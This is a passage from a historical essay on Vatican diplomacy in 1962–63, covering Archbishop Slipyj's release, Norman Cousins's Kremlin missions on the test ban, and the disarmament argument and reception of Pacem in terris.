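Schelkens's *Vatican Diplomacy after the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2011) uses documents from several archives to reconstruct Slipyj's release. It shows that Monsignor Johannes Willebrands, a Dutch priest and Bea's chief assistant, was pursuing the same goal as Cousins, using church and diplomatic contacts. These included Vitali Borovoi, one of the two Russian Orthodox observers at the Council. Time reported soon after the release that Bea had arranged a quiet meeting in late November between the two observers and Cardinal Gustavo Testa. Testa reminded the Russians that the pope had disowned a protest by Ukrainian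 bishops against the observers' presence, and then brought up Slipyj. The Russians promised to do what they could.

That meeting took place before Cousins reached Moscow, so Bea had already opened one route to Slipyj's release when he gave Cousins the name. *Time* gave Bea and Testa all the credit and did not mention Cousins, whose mission was secret. Neither route would probably have been enough alone. The Orthodox observers could carry a request home but could not free a state prisoner, and Cousins could put the request to Khrushchev but could not settle the arrangements. Schelkens's *From One Exile to Another* describes the release as a personal favour from Khrushchev to the pope, which suggests that Khrushchev made the decision himself.

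According to Doino's summary of Schelkens's study, the Soviet government released Slipyj on condition that he remain in exile and that the Church not exploit his freedom for "anti-Soviet" purposes. It also insisted that the release was an amnesty and not a rehabilitation, so it still considered him guilty and an enemy of the state. The Holy See agreed not to exploit the case, but it did not promise to stop criticising communism. The two sides also agreed informally to keep the release out of the press, an arrangement Schelkens attributes to Willebrands and Cousins.

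Willebrands travelled to Moscow in early February 1963 and met Slipyj in a corridor on the sixth floor of the Moskva Hotel. "I waited eighteen years for you," Slipyj told him. They went by train to Vienna and then on to Rome, where the pope's driver met them. Catholic News Agency dates Slipyj's release to 25 January, presumably the day he left confinement.

Slipyj's case worked well as a small test of good faith. It let the Vatican find out whether Khrushchev was willing and able to do something he had called a bad idea, and it let Khrushchev find out whether the Vatican would keep its word about publicity, the risk he had complained of to Cousins. Neither side gave up anything it needed for its security, and each would know within weeks how the other had behaved. The Vatican largely kept its word. *L'Osservatore Romano* printed only a minor article, and Slipyj stayed out of sight at Grottaferrata,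 a monastery near Rome. But about a fortnight after Willebrands's journey, *Time* described Slipyj's cell and his years of forced labour.

Ukrainian Catholics bore much of the burden. They were delighted that Slipyj was free, but many could not understand why Rome said so little about it. Metropolitan Maxim Hermaniuk, who led the Ukrainian bishops outside the Soviet Union, learned from a press release in February that Slipyj was "resting" and that almost nobody could see him. "What is this supposed to mean?" he wrote in his diary. When the Council resumed in September, the television broadcast covered the observers from Moscow at length but did not mention Slipyj. The next day, the presiding cardinal failed to announce Slipyj's presence.

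These slights reflected a substantive disagreement. In October 1963 Slipyj asked the Council to raise his see to a patriarchate of Kyiv and Lviv, which would have given the Ukrainian church a much stronger claim to run its own affairs. The Russian observers objected to a Catholic patriarchate on what they regarded as their territory. Cardinale, who had helped to organise Cousins's mission, passed on word from the Secretariat of State that there should be no more talk of the idea at the Council. According to an unconfirmed intelligence report in the CIA's *AERODYNAMIC VOL. 27 (OPERATIONS)*, John XXIII had planned a patriarchate in Kyiv and was discussing it with the Kremlin when he died. That is hard to reconcile with how firmly his diplomats resisted the idea a few months later.

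Slipyj did not campaign against the Vatican's new policy towards Moscow, though he remained suspicious of the Soviet authorities. He went with Willebrands to a reception at the Soviet embassy in Rome in November 1963, and some of his fellow bishops held it against him. Schelkens calls Slipyj's years in Rome a "second exile". His church was still illegal at home, and he could not go back. His release had improved relations between the Holy See and the Soviet government, but it had not changed how that government treated Ukrainian Catholics.

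### How many inspections?

The test ban talks had been going on since 1958, stuck for most of that time on verification. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but underground tests were harder to identify because the tremor from a small one could resemble an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unidentified tremors, and the Soviets suspected that the inspectors would be spies. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the usual American demand of 20 inspections a year came from the idea of sampling 20 percent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

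Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year in his letter of 19 December 1962, five days after the Kremlin conversation according to Wittner's *Looking Back*. He believed this would satisfy Washington because he had understood from his deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept between two and four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean remembered mentioning only one range, eight to ten.

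| Date | Position | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before Dean's talks with Kuznetsov | American demand | 12 to 20 |
| Dean's talks with Kuznetsov | American offer, according to Dean | 8 to 10 |
| Dean's talks with Kuznetsov | American offer, as Khrushchev understood it | 2 to 4 |
| 19 December 1962 | Soviet offer | 2 or 3 |
| 15 April 1963 | American and British request | 7 |
| 15 July 1963 | Soviet offer | None |

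Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections, so Kennedy's reply disappointed him and embarrassed him at home. Soviet officials felt the Americans had tricked them. Zhukov told Cousins that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had also said two or three inspections would be enough.

Informal diplomacy had added to the confusion, because it was easy to mistake an individual's opinion for a government's offer. In his letter, Khrushchev mentioned a plan for unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes". Scientists had discussed it in September 1962 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings between scientists from East and West. Khrushchev believed that Britain had proposed the plan and that the United States had agreed to it. Kennedy had to explain that the American scientists who signed the statement spoke only for themselves, and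 that none of them was a seismologist.

The two sides were closer on the number of inspections than they appeared. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was willing to consider six, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. But Khrushchev would not go above three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, a reason he could hardly have given at the time.

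### The April mission

Rusk and other American officials turned to Cousins again in early 1963. According to Wittner, Kennedy spent 80 minutes with him at the White House on 12 March and telephoned him the day before he left. Kennedy wanted Khrushchev to hear from someone he had already met that the dispute over numbers was a misunderstanding and that the president was serious about a treaty.

Cousins recalled in 1986 that the pope had also asked him to seek the release of Archbishop Josef Beran of Prague, whom the Czechoslovak authorities had held since 1950. By this time Rome and Moscow had more direct contact, since John XXIII had received Khrushchev's son-in-law, Aleksei Adzhubei, in March.

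In a *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy*, Robert Kennedy reported that Dobrynin had arranged for Cousins to see Khrushchev and wanted to know what Cousins's relationship to the president was. Dobrynin then handed over a paper of about 25 pages, nominally his own but in fact a message from Khrushchev to the president, which shows that the two leaders could exchange long private messages without Cousins. The National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk* shows that when the president discussed the meeting with Rusk and other advisers on 5 April, his brother began with Cousins's planned visit. The message was the more serious matter, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, analysed it the same day in a *Memorandum from Thompson to Rusk, April 5* (1963). He thought that Khrushchev might want a high-level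 meeting on the test ban and other issues before deciding how to deal with China.

Khrushchev received Cousins at his retreat on the Black Sea. Wittner describes a six-hour conversation with an angry and suspicious host. Khrushchev said he had talked his colleagues into accepting inspections, but the Americans had then demanded more. In 1986 Cousins recalled that he eventually packed his briefcase and said he was going home to admit failure to the president and to his own wife and daughters. Khrushchev told him to sit down and agreed to "start all over again". In Cousins's 1972 book, the version Wittner uses, Khrushchev accepted that there had been "an honest misunderstanding" but said that the next move was up to Kennedy.

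In both versions, which come from Cousins, the result was a change of tone and not a new Soviet offer. In 1986, Cousins misremembered the figures when he said that the Americans had asked for six inspections after the Soviets agreed to three. The American figure had come down during those months, from a minimum of eight to seven.

### The speech at American University

Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to address the Russian people directly and call for an end to the Cold War. On 30 April he followed up with a written proposal for "the most important single speech" of the presidency. Kennedy liked the idea and had Cousins discuss it with Sorensen. Kuznick reports in *Norman Cousins* that Cousins submitted a 16-page draft on 1 June and that Sorensen used some of its language. Kennedy's aides prepared the speech without consulting the State Department, the CIA or the military chiefs.

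Kennedy delivered the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Cold War, announced that the United States was halting nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and said that high-level talks on a treaty would open in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt.

Trinity Washington University's *Dr. Allen Pietrobon Publishes "Norman Cousins"* (2022), an announcement of a new biography, credits Cousins with writing the speech. In Kuznick's more careful and convincing account, Sorensen wrote the speech, drawing on Cousins's draft and advice from a few close colleagues. But the proposal to make such a speech at that moment does seem to have owed a good deal to Cousins. Wittner quotes the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger, who thought the State Department would never have suggested one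 on its own.

### Did Cousins make the treaty possible?

Wittner argues that Cousins played a "critical role" in the treaty. He points to the two visits, the speech and Cousins's later campaign to win Senate support for the treaty through a citizens' committee he organised. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough*, makes a more limited claim, based partly on secret White House recordings. Pietrobon concedes that Cousins had "only a small part in the larger effort", but maintains that he intervened at a pivotal moment, when the talks had stalled and he could speak directly to both leaders.

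Wittner's case is weakest on the December visit. He calls Khrushchev's letter of 19 December the first direct communication between the leaders since the crisis, and implies that the conversation with Cousins prompted it. But Kuznick describes an earlier letter, written soon after the crisis, in which Khrushchev proposed ending all nuclear tests. The details of the December offer came from Kuznetsov's talks with Dean and from the Pugwash scientists. Cousins may have encouraged Khrushchev to write when he did, but he did not give him the idea.

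The April visit also changed less than Cousins hoped. On 15 April Kennedy and Macmillan signed a joint letter, which appears in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They asked for seven inspections and offered to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow with authority to speak for them. Their ambassadors delivered the letter on 24 April. Khrushchev's conversation with Cousins did not soften his reply, in which he repeated that inspections were unnecessary and amounted to espionage. But the proposal for senior envoys, made through official channels, led to the July talks that produced the treaty.

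Meanwhile, Rusk suggested another solution to Dobrynin in a two-hour conversation that spring, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador*. He ruled out a treaty based on two or three inspections, but said the governments could promptly ban atmospheric tests, a step that required no inspectors, and keep negotiating about underground ones. Washington had made similar proposals in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Dobrynin told him that Soviet leaders were arguing over whether they could reach agreement with the United States on anything at all, and that the psychological effect of an agreement mattered more than its subject.

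The Moscow talks followed Rusk's suggestion. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev opened the talks on 15 July by withdrawing his offer of two or three inspections. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no use in arguing and said their governments would accept, without inspections, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The negotiators initialled the treaty ten days later, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

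The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, so they never had to settle the number of inspections, the dispute that had taken Cousins to the Black Sea. His conversation with Khrushchev can have helped only indirectly, by persuading the Soviet leader that Kennedy was sincere.

Both leaders also had strong reasons, unrelated to Cousins, to want a treaty. Radioactive fallout had alarmed people around the world since the 1950s, and the missile crisis had frightened both governments. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped that a ban would put pressure on China in particular. Khrushchev worried about nuclear weapons in West German hands. Harriman concluded during the talks that Khrushchev's main concern was his quarrel with the Chinese government, which he hoped to isolate as the only one to reject a popular treaty. These motives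 explain the treaty's timing and limited scope better than any private conversation.

Cousins's possible part in Kennedy's speech is harder to dismiss. Burr and Montford, who are not writing to promote Cousins, credit the speech and secret messages between Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev with breaking the ice. If Cousins helped persuade Kennedy to give the speech, he probably improved the atmosphere in which the July talks began. This evidence fits well with Pietrobon's description of a small part at an important moment. The three governments would probably have reached a similar treaty without Cousins, perhaps later and with more difficulty.

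### What belonged to the Vatican

Much of Cousins's work on the test ban owed little to Rome. He had campaigned against nuclear testing since the mid-1950s and helped found SANE, the best-known American organisation against it, in 1957. Kennedy gave him the message about the test ban in December and again in April. Cousins worked on the speech and the Senate campaign with the White House, not the Vatican. No known evidence shows the Vatican proposing a number of inspections or carrying treaty terms. Dell'Acqua did want a test ban, but he told Cousins so in Rome, after the meeting with Khrushchev.

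The Vatican's contribution was to give Cousins a reason to be in the Kremlin. Khrushchev agreed to receive him as a messenger for the pope, and Kennedy used a visit that Morlion had arranged. The success of the Slipyj request then gave Khrushchev grounds to think that Cousins reported accurately and could keep a secret. But the Vatican doesn't deserve all the credit for this access. Cousins thought he got the job partly because of contacts he had made through the Dartmouth conferences, and as a prominent editor with friends in both capitals, he might have found another way to see Khrushchev.

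The Vatican bargained with Moscow over Slipyj on its own behalf, not as a third party. Between Moscow and Washington, its role was close to good offices. It helped put a useful messenger in contact with both leaders but proposed no terms, and Kennedy and Khrushchev already had other private ways to communicate.

The claim that the papacy mattered more after October is therefore right about relations between Rome and Moscow, where the pope obtained a release that years of condemnation had not. The claim is much weaker on nuclear arms. John XXIII died on 3 June 1963, a week before Kennedy's speech and two months before the treaty. His own contribution to the nuclear debate that spring was the encyclical he issued in April.

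## What Pacem in terris said about disarmament, and what it changed

John XXIII published *Pacem in terris* ("Peace on Earth") on 11 April 1963, less than two months before he died. In the appeal he had begged governments to keep negotiating but had not told them what to agree on. In the encyclical he said that every side should reduce its weapons at the same time, that nuclear weapons should be banned, and that the parties should be able to check on one another.

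### From Pavan's letter to the signing

On 23 November 1962, four weeks after the appeal, Monsignor Pietro Pavan, rector of the Lateran University in Rome, wrote confidentially to Capovilla, the pope's secretary, expecting him to show the pope the letter. According to La Civiltà Cattolica, Pavan outlined an encyclical on politics and society to complete *Mater et magistra*, the 1961 encyclical on economic life that he had helped to write. The pope agreed, and Pavan received a commission that emphasized world peace and set an Easter deadline.

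The pope's closest colleagues disagreed about how far the missile crisis inspired the encyclical. Steinfels (2003), in *Inaugural Lecture*, cites a biography in which Capovilla traces the idea to 25 October, when John XXIII was working on the appeal. Cardinal Cicognani, the secretary of state, said soon after publication that the pope had begun to think about the encyclical later than the newspapers supposed. The crisis may well have prompted the pope to consider the subject, as Capovilla believed, but Pavan's letter is the earliest firm evidence of a plan. If the crisis shaped the encyclical, it most likely did so through the emphasis on peace in the commission.

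Pavan had a 111-page typescript ready by early January. The pope read it alone for about three hours. In a diary entry quoted in L'Osservatore Romano's *Peace is more than the absence of war* (2023), he called it "very well thought out and well done". On 8 January he spoke privately with Pavan for an hour and a half. Pavan recalled that they mainly discussed whether Catholics could work with parties that had no Christian roots, and that the pope thought cooperation that had once been impossible might now be possible.

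John XXIII showed the revised text to two theologians but to nobody in the Holy Office, the Vatican department that policed doctrine. Cicognani explained that a small circle had handled the draft to avoid opposition from conservatives, whose criticisms they already knew. Luigi Ciappi, the Dominican who served as the pope's official theologian, found the draft too generous about liberty, freedom of conscience and the equality of women. He also feared that it would encourage resistance to governments, and he opposed any cooperation with parties of communist origin. Georges Jarlot, a Jesuit moral theologian, complained that Pavan had made liberty a guide for humanity alongside truth. The pope had a reference to "right conscience" added but otherwise kept his approach.

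The objections that La Civiltà Cattolica reports from the two men do not concern the ban on nuclear weapons. Disarmament was one of the safer subjects inside the Church because Pius XII had already addressed it. Cavalli counts 73 endnotes in the encyclical, 34 of which cite Pius XII.

The pope signed the encyclical in front of television cameras two days before its publication. He addressed it to "all men of good will" as well as to Catholics, which no pope had done in an encyclical before. When presenting it, he said that anyone could understand it, including people who did not share the Church's faith. Its method of argument suited this wider audience. Curran explains in *The Teaching and Methodology of Pacem in Terris* that it relies on natural law, meaning moral principles that people can know by reason without accepting Christian revelation. Khrushchev was an atheist and Kennedy had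 to avoid looking as if he took instructions from Rome, but each could agree with an argument from reason without deferring to the pope.

### The argument on arms, paragraph by paragraph

In paragraph 109 of *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII (1963) deplored the "enormous stocks of armaments" in the richer countries, whose citizens bore the cost while poorer countries lacked help to develop. He explained in paragraph 110 that the arms race sustains itself because people commonly believe that only an equal balance of weapons can secure peace. When one country arms, its rivals therefore do the same, and when one has atomic weapons, others think themselves justified in making them too.

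In paragraph 111, the pope granted that modern weapons deter, and he found it hard to believe that anyone would deliberately start a war with them. But he wrote that people were living in constant fear, and that "some chance and unforeseen circumstance" could still set off a war nobody had chosen. Capovilla later described the danger of October 1962 in much the same way. The pope also warned that continued nuclear testing might endanger life on earth. In paragraph 128, he saw "no reason for disbelieving" governments that said they were arming only to deter attack. This was generous to both superpowers in 1963, and it made the text easier for each of them to praise.

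In paragraph 112, John XXIII demanded that the arms race stop, that the countries concerned reduce their stockpiles "all round and simultaneously", and that they ban nuclear weapons and agree on a disarmament programme with "an effective system of mutual control". He was therefore not asking any country to disarm alone, and he did not declare it immoral to possess nuclear weapons before there was such an agreement. Pope Francis did declare possession immoral, at Hiroshima in 2019 and again in a message that the Vatican (2023) published for the encyclical's sixtieth anniversary.

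The test ban talks had stalled that spring over this same issue of control. The pope gave no guidance on who should inspect, how often, or what should happen to a country that cheated. The official Latin is even vaguer than the English, since it requires a mutual and effective *cautio*, which means a guarantee or security. Washington and Moscow could both endorse the paragraph without changing their positions on inspection.

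In paragraph 113 John XXIII went beyond arms control. He argued that lasting peace depends on mutual trust, not on an equal supply of weapons. Unless disarmament reached "men's very souls", he wrote, it would be impossible even to stop the arms race, let alone abolish the weapons. This is hard to reconcile with his call for control. Governments need inspection because they distrust each other, and if they had to trust each other first, they might never begin to disarm.

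Two later passages offer a partial solution. In paragraph 118 the pope asked experts to look for "some point of agreement" from which sincere treaties could start, and in paragraph 129 he hoped that contact and negotiation would gradually replace fear. On this reading, trust grows from small agreements that each side keeps. The release of Slipyj had worked this way two months earlier, though the stakes were far lower.

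The last part of the argument concerns institutions. In the past, the pope wrote, rulers could look after the common good of humanity through ambassadors, summits and treaties (paragraph 133). Rulers now largely failed at this, despite their sincerity, because they were equals and none had enough authority over the rest (134). Worldwide problems needed a public authority with worldwide power and means, so the moral order required one (137). Nations had to create it by consent, because if the strongest imposed it, others would fear that it served a few countries or took one side (138).

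He also limited this authority by the principle of subsidiarity. It would handle only problems too grave or too large for individual countries and leave their other functions alone (140–141). He hoped that the United Nations would adapt itself to the task (145) and did not propose a new body. Elsewhere he warned against wholesale reform, because human institutions improve slowly and from within (162).

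### The disputed sentence on war

Paragraph 127 contains the most disputed sentence in the encyclical. The Church had traditionally accepted three just causes for war. *John XXIII and Just Cause for Modern War* (Kane, 1999) lists them as avenging a completed wrong, recovering stolen property and resisting an attack in progress. The dispute is over whether John XXIII rejected all three in the atomic age or only the first two.

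The official Latin text of John XXIII's *Pacem in terris* reads *alienum est a ratione, bellum iam aptum esse ad violata iura sarcienda*, literally "it is foreign to reason that war is now suitable for repairing violated rights." Other versions differ in the strength of this judgment and in the purpose for which war is called unsuitable.

| Version | Judgement | The use of war in question |
|---|---|---|
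| Italian, as La Civiltà Cattolica quotes it | "impossible" to think, or "almost impossible" | as an instrument of justice |
| First Vatican English translation | "hardly possible to imagine" | "as an instrument of justice" |
| Official Latin | foreign to reason | to repair violated rights |
| Translation in *The Pope Speaks*, now on the Vatican's website | "no longer makes sense" | "to repair the violation of justice" |
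| Another English edition of *Pacem in terris* | "contrary to reason" | "to restore rights which have been violated" |

If war can never be an instrument of justice, a country may not fight even to defend itself. Kane prefers a narrower reading, following the American Protestant ethicist Paul Ramsey and the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray, in which war cannot repair rights that someone has already violated, but a country may still resist an invasion while it is happening. Kane points out that *sarcire* means "to repair" and that the first English translation leaves out *aptum* ("suitable"). The American bishops' organisation reported in its edition of *Pacem in Terris* that it had made "many textual changes", some of them important, to bring the first English version closer to the Latin.

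The first translation follows the Italian almost word for word, though Kane treats it as a loose rendering of the Latin. Pavan drafted in Italian, and the Latinist Monsignor Guglielmo Zannoni then translated the text into Latin, finding the passages on atomic war especially difficult. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, also describes the Latin phrase as a translation of an Italian original. The broader reading may therefore be closer to what Pavan wrote, although the Latin is the official text.

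Kane's other evidence supports the narrow reading. John XXIII had served as a medical orderly and chaplain in the First World War, and as pope he praised soldiers who gave their lives. In June 1962 he condemned the killing in Algeria, where one side was carrying out terrorist attacks during negotiations, but he did not say that all war was wrong. If he had meant to abolish the right of self-defence, he would probably have explained why he was departing from his predecessors.

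Other historians see a sharper break. Scaramuzzi's newspaper article for the sixtieth anniversary, *Così nasceva l'Enciclica del dialogo*, cites Daniele Menozzi, who sees the encyclical as a turning point in the doctrine of just war. La Civiltà Cattolica also describes John XXIII as moving away from that doctrine. He observed what nuclear weapons could do and concluded, without working through the doctrine's categories, that modern war could not produce justice.

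The difficulty for both sides is that the pope neither affirmed nor denied a right of self-defence. The Second Vatican Council settled the question in December 1965, after his death. *The Vatican Council on Modern War* (Ramsey, 1966) quotes its ruling that governments keep the right to legitimate defence as long as no "competent and sufficiently powerful authority" exists at the international level. John XXIII had wanted such an authority. The Council also condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities.

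### False philosophies and the movements that grew from them

The passage with the greatest political effect in 1963 does not mention weapons. In paragraph 158 John XXIII distinguished an error from the person who holds it, and said that this person never loses human dignity. In paragraph 159 he made a similar distinction between a false philosophy and the political movements that grew from it. The philosophy stays the same once it is written down, but the movements have to act in changing conditions and may change with them. They may also contain "good and commendable elements".

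Meetings once thought useless might therefore now be fruitful (160). Deciding whether the time had come required prudence, and the pope left that decision mainly to Catholics in public life, under the Church's guidance. He did not name communism, but nobody doubted that he meant it. Pavan recalled that the pope had added the words about good elements in his own hand.

The distinction allowed Catholics to negotiate with communists without accepting Marxism. Murray liked much of the encyclical but, according to an editor's note to his *Things Old and New in "Pacem in Terris"* (1963), resisted its attempt to separate a movement's valid moral aims from its founding philosophy. This doubt was serious in the Soviet case because Khrushchev had abandoned some of Stalin's methods, but his government still persecuted believers and used the party's doctrine to justify it.

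### Moscow and Washington respond

The pope had already acted on the distinction. On 7 March 1963, five weeks before publication, he received Aleksei Adzhubei, editor of the Soviet government newspaper *Izvestia*, and Adzhubei's wife Rada, Khrushchev's daughter. By the interpreter's account, Adzhubei asked about diplomatic relations between the Holy See and Moscow. The pope declined for the time being, replying that God had taken several days to create the world and that they were still on the first. Even so, the widely publicised audience showed Catholics that their pope would talk to a prominent communist, and gave the Soviet government a respectability that Pius XII had always denied it.

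Moscow welcomed the encyclical. The Soviet authorities had it translated into Russian, and *Pravda* discussed it favourably. On 24 April the newspaper printed an interview in which Khrushchev praised the pope and listed what he took to be the main points: an end to the arms race and to nuclear tests, a ban on nuclear weapons, disarmament under international control, peaceful coexistence and equality between states. Cavalli calls the summary accurate. It largely is, although the pope had warned about the dangers of testing without explicitly demanding a halt. But Khrushchev left out the rights of citizens against their governments, including the right to worship. Slipyj, by then in Rome, noticed those passages. According to Cicognani, Slipyj wrote to the pope that the encyclical would give hope to Russians suffering under a totalitarian regime.

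Other communists welcomed the encyclical just as warmly. The Jesuit weekly America reported that Radio Budapest spoke of "a new wind blowing from the Vatican", while a Warsaw daily linked the encyclical to the pope's plea during the missile crisis. The leaders of the Italian, French and American communist parties said that Catholics and communists could now work together for peace. Cavalli writes that this enthusiasm dominated press coverage and alarmed conservative Catholics such as the American journalist William F. Buckley.

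Kennedy responded on 20 April in a speech at Boston College, a Jesuit university. He said that as a Catholic he was proud of the encyclical and as an American he had learned from it. This wording treated the pope's ideas as useful advice rather than as an authority he had to obey, which protected him on the issue that had always made the Vatican awkward for him. He also asked for an audience, hoping to reach the Vatican before any Soviet leader did. The Vatican agreed to a visit in early June, but John XXIII died on 3 June. Kennedy and Khrushchev were competing to be seen on the pope's side, which gave the Holy See some influence, though mainly over how each government presented itself.

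American officials also had private worries. Doino summarises research by the historian Marie Gayte, who found that papal statements such as *Pacem in terris* worried successive administrations, most of all during the Vietnam War. Later in 1963 American intelligence picked up a claim that John XXIII had been moving towards "real coexistence" with the Soviet Union, on the basis of important concessions. The report, the CIA's *Contents on Metropolitan Slipyy* (1963), came from an émigré quoting a clergyman. The agency marked it as unevaluated, and it is not evidence of what the pope had planned.

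### The Italian election

Italians voted on 28 and 29 April, less than three weeks after the encyclical appeared. The Christian Democrats, the Catholic party that had governed since the war, lost heavily, and the Communists gained more than a million votes.

| Party | Share of the vote for the Chamber of Deputies, 1958 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats | 42.4% | 38.3% |
| Communists | 22.7% | 25.3% |
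| Socialists | 14.2% | 13.8% |
| Liberals (free-market right) | 3.5% | 7.0% |

The result caused panic among Italian Catholics, including some clergy, and part of the blame fell on John XXIII. La Civiltà Cattolica records that conservatives renamed the encyclical *Falcem in terris*, from the Latin for "sickle", and called the pope "the Bolshevik of the Holy Spirit". They argued that by finding good in movements with false philosophies, he had told Catholics it was safe to vote Communist.

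The charge is plausible for some voters. A Catholic who already leaned towards the Communists could find encouragement in paragraph 159, and in photographs of the pope with Khrushchev's family, even though the encyclical did not repeal the 1949 decree against supporting communism. The text appeared so close to the vote that it was bound to affect the campaign.

But Catholics moving directly to the Communists cannot explain the whole loss, because the Christian Democrats lost 4.1 points and the Communists gained only 2.6. The Liberals doubled their share after campaigning against the "opening to the left", the Christian Democrats' growing cooperation with the Socialists, which had begun the year before. Some Catholic voters evidently moved right in protest. It is reasonable to think the Christian Democrats lost some votes because of the pope, but not to blame him for the result. Nobody can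 say how many votes he lost them without surveys that asked people why they changed parties.

The encyclical affected the Socialists more directly. Steinfels writes that the passage on movements gave "the green light" to alliances between Catholic politicians and certain socialists. Italian politicians read the passage as implicit permission, and Christian Democrats who already wanted such an alliance could now defend it to Catholic voters in the pope's words.

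### Did the pope neglect power and sin?

The best-known criticism came from Reinhold Niebuhr, the most influential American Protestant theologian of the time, who had spent decades attacking the belief that good will alone could reform politics. Niebuhr welcomed what John XXIII wrote about rights. But he thought the encyclical would serve statesmen better "as a prod rather than as a guide", and he found in it "a Pelagian, rather than an Augustinian, spirit". Pelagius was a fifth-century monk who taught that people can choose the good by their own efforts, while Augustine thought sin had damaged the human will too badly for that. Niebuhr meant that states pursue power even when their leaders mean well, and that the pope had not explained how to restrain governments.

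Strictly speaking, the charge of Pelagianism is wrong, because John XXIII wrote in paragraph 168 that human resources alone, even with the best of good will, "cannot hope to achieve" peace and that God must help. But that paragraph is part of the closing exhortation, and statesmen read the ones on disarmament and world authority, which argue from reason and do not depend on grace. The pope had reached non-Christians by leaving sin and grace largely out of his political argument, and Niebuhr had identified the drawback of that omission.

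The critics had a larger audience in February 1965, when a Californian think tank, the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, brought about 2,200 people to New York to discuss the encyclical. The speakers included U Thant, and the editor of *Pravda* attended. *Politics of Hope* quotes the prepared text of Vice-President Hubert Humphrey, who said the pope had given the world "a public philosophy for a nuclear era". The organiser, Robert Hutchins, asked whether everyone had applauded the encyclical because it was too general to mean anything. He did not think so, but it was a fair question for an audience that included American and Soviet officials.

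Paul Tillich, a German-born Protestant theologian who had fled Nazism, gave the sharpest answer. He warned that even unarmed resistance to injustice can escalate, and that in some situations "nothing short of war" can defend human dignity. Time's *A Limit to Hope* reports that he also questioned the world authority. An effective authority needs power, and sooner or later it will have to use force against someone who resists. John XXIII had said that nobody should set up the authority by force, but he had not said when it could justly use force once it existed.

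At the same meeting, Ramsey raised a different objection, that delegates were treating the encyclical as a plan for peace that anyone could adopt, whatever they believed about justice. His remarks appear in *Peace, Politics, and Theology*, a later exchange with Frank in a Dominican journal. The pope had defined peace as resting on truth, justice, charity and freedom, which Ramsey called "precisely the things over which the world is divided". Ramsey also thought that until a world authority could remove threats, a nation would sometimes be right to use force first.

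Aquinas Bruce Williams, a Dominican who replied to Ramsey in the journal, accepted that a secure peace would require deeper agreement. But he argued that this was the goal, and that people of different beliefs could begin with what they had in common. The test ban treaty of August 1963 already supported his argument. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about justice and freedom as deeply as ever, but they still signed a limited agreement that suited them both.

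Jerome Frank, an American psychiatrist, criticised the theologians from the opposite side. He feared that talk of goods higher than earthly peace left a "loophole" for war against anyone a government judged to lack good will. He wrote that war could, for the first time, wipe out civilisation, so avoiding it had to come first. John XXIII came close to this position when he relied on fear of nuclear weapons in paragraph 127, but he never said that peace outranks justice.

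Steinfels, who attended the conference at 23, raised a more practical difficulty. The pope asked for human rights, economic development, disarmament and a world authority, but did not say which should come first when they conflict. A state might refuse to disarm, for example, because its weapons protect its citizens' freedom. Forty years later, Steinfels thought the pope was right that peace needs all of them, but still thought that not ranking them might be a weakness.

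The objection about enforcement is the strongest of these, and the replies do not resolve it. John XXIII recognized the problem, since he argued in paragraphs 134 to 137 that the world needs a common authority because equal states cannot bind one another. But he made that authority depend on the consent of those same states, and he described no penalty for a nuclear power that declined to join, or that joined and cheated.

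### What changed in policy

Pacem in terris had a large effect on Catholic teaching. In it, John XXIII became the first pope to refer approvingly to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, though he noted that some of its points had met with justified objections. The Second Vatican Council drew on the encyclical for its texts on the modern world and on religious freedom, and Leo XIV has since used it in his teaching on artificial intelligence.

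Effects on arms policy are much harder to find. The Limited Test Ban Treaty dealt with one danger the pope had named, but the three governments' reasons for signing had little to do with the Vatican. The treaty left the stockpiles untouched and contained no inspections, so it did not follow his formula of agreement with mutual control. No known record shows Kennedy or Khrushchev changing a negotiating position because of the encyclical, though both praised the parts that matched what they already wanted.

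The encyclical may have helped less directly. In his speech at American University two months later, Kennedy too asked his audience to reconsider their view of the enemy and treated peace as a practical goal. As a Catholic president who had just praised the pope on the subject, he ran less risk of seeming soft. But Cousins and Sorensen had their own reasons for the speech's tone, and nothing in its known drafting history shows that they took it from the encyclical.

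*Pacem in terris* most clearly changed the policy of the Holy See itself. Some scholars regard its passage on philosophies and movements as the key to the Vatican's *Ostpolitik*, the long effort to negotiate with communist governments for the freedom of Catholics under their rule. John XXIII had begun that effort before the encyclical, with the messages to Khrushchev, the Orthodox observers and the release of Slipyj. The encyclical gave his successors a principle for continuing it. Paul VI met the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, several times and received the communist presidents of Yugoslavia and Romania.

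## When papal mediation has worked since, and when it has failed

In October 1962 both governments let John XXIII know they would welcome an appeal, and neither had to accept any terms from him. Later popes have intervened in disputes where one side did not want them, and in one case the Holy See spent six years working on a treaty. Their record is a better guide than 1962 alone to what a pope can do between hostile governments.

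### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

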